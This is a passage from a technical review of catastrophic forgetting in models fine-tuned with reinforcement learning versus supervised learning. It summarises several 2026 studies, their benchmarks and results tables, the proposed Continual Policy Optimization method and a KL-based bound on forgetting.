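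They also used a simulation to explain when the ranking might reverse. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell-shaped peaks, and measured how much of the old peak the policy still covered once it had learned 90% of the new one. A policy with one peak had to move away from the old peak to reach the new one, and it lost slightly more coverage of the old peak under the reinforcement objective (0.70) than under the supervised one (0.64). A policy that started with two peaks could move one and leave the other in place. In that case, reinforcement kept the old peak largely intact, while supervised training lost 0.12 at the learning rate needed to reach the target. Reinforcement also began to forget when the new target was further away.

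### Circuits, wording and robots

Four studies from 2026 look for causes beyond the distance between output distributions. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that a Qwen model uses to answer chemistry questions. About 68% of the heads in the base model's circuit remained in it after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised training. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities even though its KL from the base model was larger, which is direct evidence against the KL account.

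The circuit evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Each circuit contained roughly half of all the heads, so random circuits of the same size would have overlapped with the base model's by about 51% and 46%, and the supervised result is barely above chance. The reinforcement model also started from the supervised one, so the comparison tests the effect of adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and only in a single model.

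*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification model to show how correct examples can cause forgetting. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" mean the same thing, but a teacher may always write one of them. Supervised learning trains the network to copy that wording, whereas a reward based only on meaning doesn't favor any of the three. In the paper's model, each answer's score is a meaning score plus a style score. Suppose that on an old input the correct meaning leads by 1.0. If training on a new task adds 1.5 to the style score of one wording of the wrong meaning, that wording now scores highest, and the network gives a wrong answer even though every training example was correct.

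Liang and colleagues prove that this happens under supervised training for at least a limited period, while reinforcement learning keeps the error at zero on both tasks. The proof assumes that the network starts with a perfect fit to the old task and no preference between wordings. It also assumes that the new task's inputs have a nonzero average, that the teacher's habit is stronger for one meaning than for the other, and that reinforcement learning uses exact policy gradients averaged over all inputs. If the network already preferred one wording, reinforcement could strengthen that preference, as it did with answer A.

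For the same network and input, supervised learning and reinforcement learning change the part for meaning in the same direction. As in the two-situation model by Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, the reinforcement step is smaller when correct answers are rare, which is one reason reinforcement learning is often slower.

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy learning is enough by itself. They used GRPO to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on one simulated task after another. They also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the correction has about 262,000 numbers to learn, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

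With all three ingredients, the models forgot almost nothing. Hu and colleagues then removed them one at a time:

| Training | Forgetting of earlier tasks, points | Final success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.3 | 81.2% |
| Supervised instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9% |
| Without low-rank updates | 40.9 | 7.3% |
| Small pretrained network instead of the large model | 11.4 | 13.1% |

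The small network's forgetting figure understates the damage, because an agent that hardly learns a task has little to forget. The network's final success rate was 53.7 points below its starting level. Without low-rank updates, the large model did even worse on the final test, which could reflect unstable training as well as overwriting. Still, on-policy reinforcement learning alone clearly did not protect these robots from forgetting.

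Hu and colleagues attribute the large model's resilience to its billions of weights, which allow the directions that affect the new task to be nearly orthogonal to those that affect the pretraining tasks. They estimated how sensitive the pretraining tasks were to changes along the new task's gradient, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one.

Overlap between tasks can also protect a model from forgetting when training on one task helps with another. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language and vision models on sequences of related reasoning tasks. Later training reduced performance on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points on average. In the sequence where they measured gradients, the mean cosine between the gradients of different tasks was 0.345, and 82% of pairs were positive, so an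 update for one task usually helped another. Despite this limited forgetting, sequential training reached only 88% of the performance of training on all the tasks together.

### Newer tasks and worse forgetting

Favourable results on familiar tasks may be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that Lai and colleagues tested a model on datasets released two to seven years before it. Its pretraining data may have included similar material, which would make the tasks easier to retain. They add that the jigsaw study used only one new task.

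They built a benchmark called MRCL from five datasets published between May and October 2025, covering medical images, navigation, geometry and other mathematics, visual puzzles, and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the base model scored poorly and tended to assign low probability to the correct answers. They then trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, on the five tasks in sequence. The table shows average accuracy on each task right after training on it, then average accuracy on all five after the last task.

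| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.5 → 35.3% | 62.8 → 40.3% | 62.6 → 42.6% |
| GRPO | 55.9 → 44.3% | 59.3 → 48.5% | 66.1 → 56.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 → 42.3% | 58.7 → 52.2% | – |
| GSPO, a later variant of GRPO | 64.7 → 49.9% | 70.1 → 55.9% | 69.4 → 55.6% |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 65.3 → 53.8% | 69.7 → 67.3% | 69.2 → 67.5% |

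Models trained with reinforcement learning did forget. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 15% on navigation, below the 21% it had scored before any training. But supervised training caused more forgetting at every size, with losses of 20 to 22 points, compared with about 10 to 12 for GRPO and 14 to 15 for GSPO. The benchmark therefore supports the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but contradicts the idea that it causes none.

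Forgetting may also be worse than average scores indicate. *CFA* applied reinforcement fine-tuning to the same model family on one MRCL domain at a time. Scores on an object-counting test fell by as much as 67% relative to the base model, but gains in science and reasoning kept the overall average flat. Four text-only models in the same study forgot little, which is consistent with the results of Shenfeld and Chen. The more severe forgetting may therefore depend on the kind of model and task as well as on the novelty of the data.

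### Measuring drift on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is the wrong quantity to control. What matters for an old task is how much the model's answers to old prompts have changed. They prove this bound on the drop in expected reward:

drop on an old task ≤ B × √(H/2 × average KL per token on that task)

Here B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. The average is over old prompts and the partial answers that the earlier model would have written. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, answers have at most 200 tokens and the KL per token is 0.0001, the drop can't exceed 0.1. At a KL of 0.01 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because these rewards can't drop by more than 1 anyway. A small enough drift therefore prevents forgetting, but a large drift may not cause any.

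The bound is compatible with Shenfeld's results, because KL on the new task can predict forgetting well when changes on that task accompany changes on others. Luo and colleagues accept that it can stand in for the old-task KL if the tasks are similar enough. They describe Shenfeld's account as partly about the KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without one. In Luo's own experiments, the penalty slowed learning at both model sizes tested. It lowered the smaller model's final accuracy but raised the 4-billion-parameter model's by 3.7 points.

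Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to limit drift without storing old data. It starts from a penalty like that of elastic weight consolidation, which approximates the KL divergence on an old task while the weights stay near their old values. Calculating the Fisher information would require more sampling and gradients, so CPO uses a substitute, which assumes that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task matter most for that task.

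After each task, CPO adds the fastest-moving fraction of the weights in every layer's matrices to a protected set. The next task then has this loss:

loss = reinforcement loss + (λ / number of protected weights) × sum over protected weights of |current value − value after the previous task|

The assumption that more sensitive weights tend to move further has some theoretical support, because a policy-gradient update multiplies a reward signal by the sensitivity of the output to each weight. It can fail if the reward signal increases the updates to some weights much more than others.

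In the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO reached a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. The form of the penalty mattered almost as much, since penalizing squared instead of absolute changes gave 57.4%. A squared penalty barely pulls back a weight that has moved slightly, so many small changes can accumulate, whereas an absolute penalty pulls equally hard at any distance. CPO also changed the answers to old prompts much less than GSPO did. In the smallest model, however, CPO still lost 11.5 points.

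### How both findings can be true

The two sets of studies compare different things. An agent that learns Atari games from random weights differs from a fine-tuned language model in several ways that each affect forgetting.

Pretraining gives a language model features for the new task before reinforcement learning begins. Two experiments with small networks suggest how much this matters. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained their network on both digits and clothes, and further training on digits with GRPO caused modest forgetting. *CFA* describes a similar network pretrained only on clothes. After it was trained on digits with GRPO, its accuracy on clothes fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The experiments may differ in other ways, but the second network had to build features for digits as it learned, much as an agent trained from scratch does.

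A language model's behaviour also has less influence on its training data than a game-playing agent's does. In Shenfeld's language-model experiments, each round of sampling produced 64 answers to each of eight prompts from a fixed dataset, so a bad answer to one prompt did not stop the next from appearing. By contrast, Wołczyk and colleagues' NetHack agent could use some of its pretrained skills only if it survived long enough to reach the right part of the dungeon. A language model's behaviour still affects what it learns from, however. As Shen and colleagues showed, the order in which a model generates successful answers can cause forgetting, and GRPO can lose rare solutions while average accuracy rises. A broad benchmark that scores one answer per question could easily miss this loss.

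GRPO and REINFORCE, as used in these studies, also have no bootstrapped value function through which errors could spread. None of the studies added bootstrapping to an otherwise identical language-model run, so they did not measure its effect on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test online methods that learn from older data, as Q-learning does with a replay buffer.

Reinforcement fine-tuning usually changes the policy much less than learning from scratch, which starts from random behaviour. After Chen and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, its KL divergence from the base model was 2.6 under GRPO and 61.1 under supervised training. Small changes are possible because the base model already produces some correct answers. The simulation with a distant target and the poor starting scores on MRCL suggest this advantage shrinks when the model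 has more to learn.

The supervised side also differs from the usual comparison, in which the classifier trains on all its data in shuffled order. Supervised fine-tuning shuffles only the new examples and leaves out the old ones. For the model as a whole, this is closer to McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, in which a network learned one block of sums and then another. Fine-tuning has the added difficulty that another model often wrote the answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning leaves out the old tasks too, but it begins with answers the model already gives.

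Shenfeld, Chen and Luo did not test a third copy of the model, fine-tuned on the new examples mixed with a representative sample of the old material. Their results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised learning that also trains on old material.
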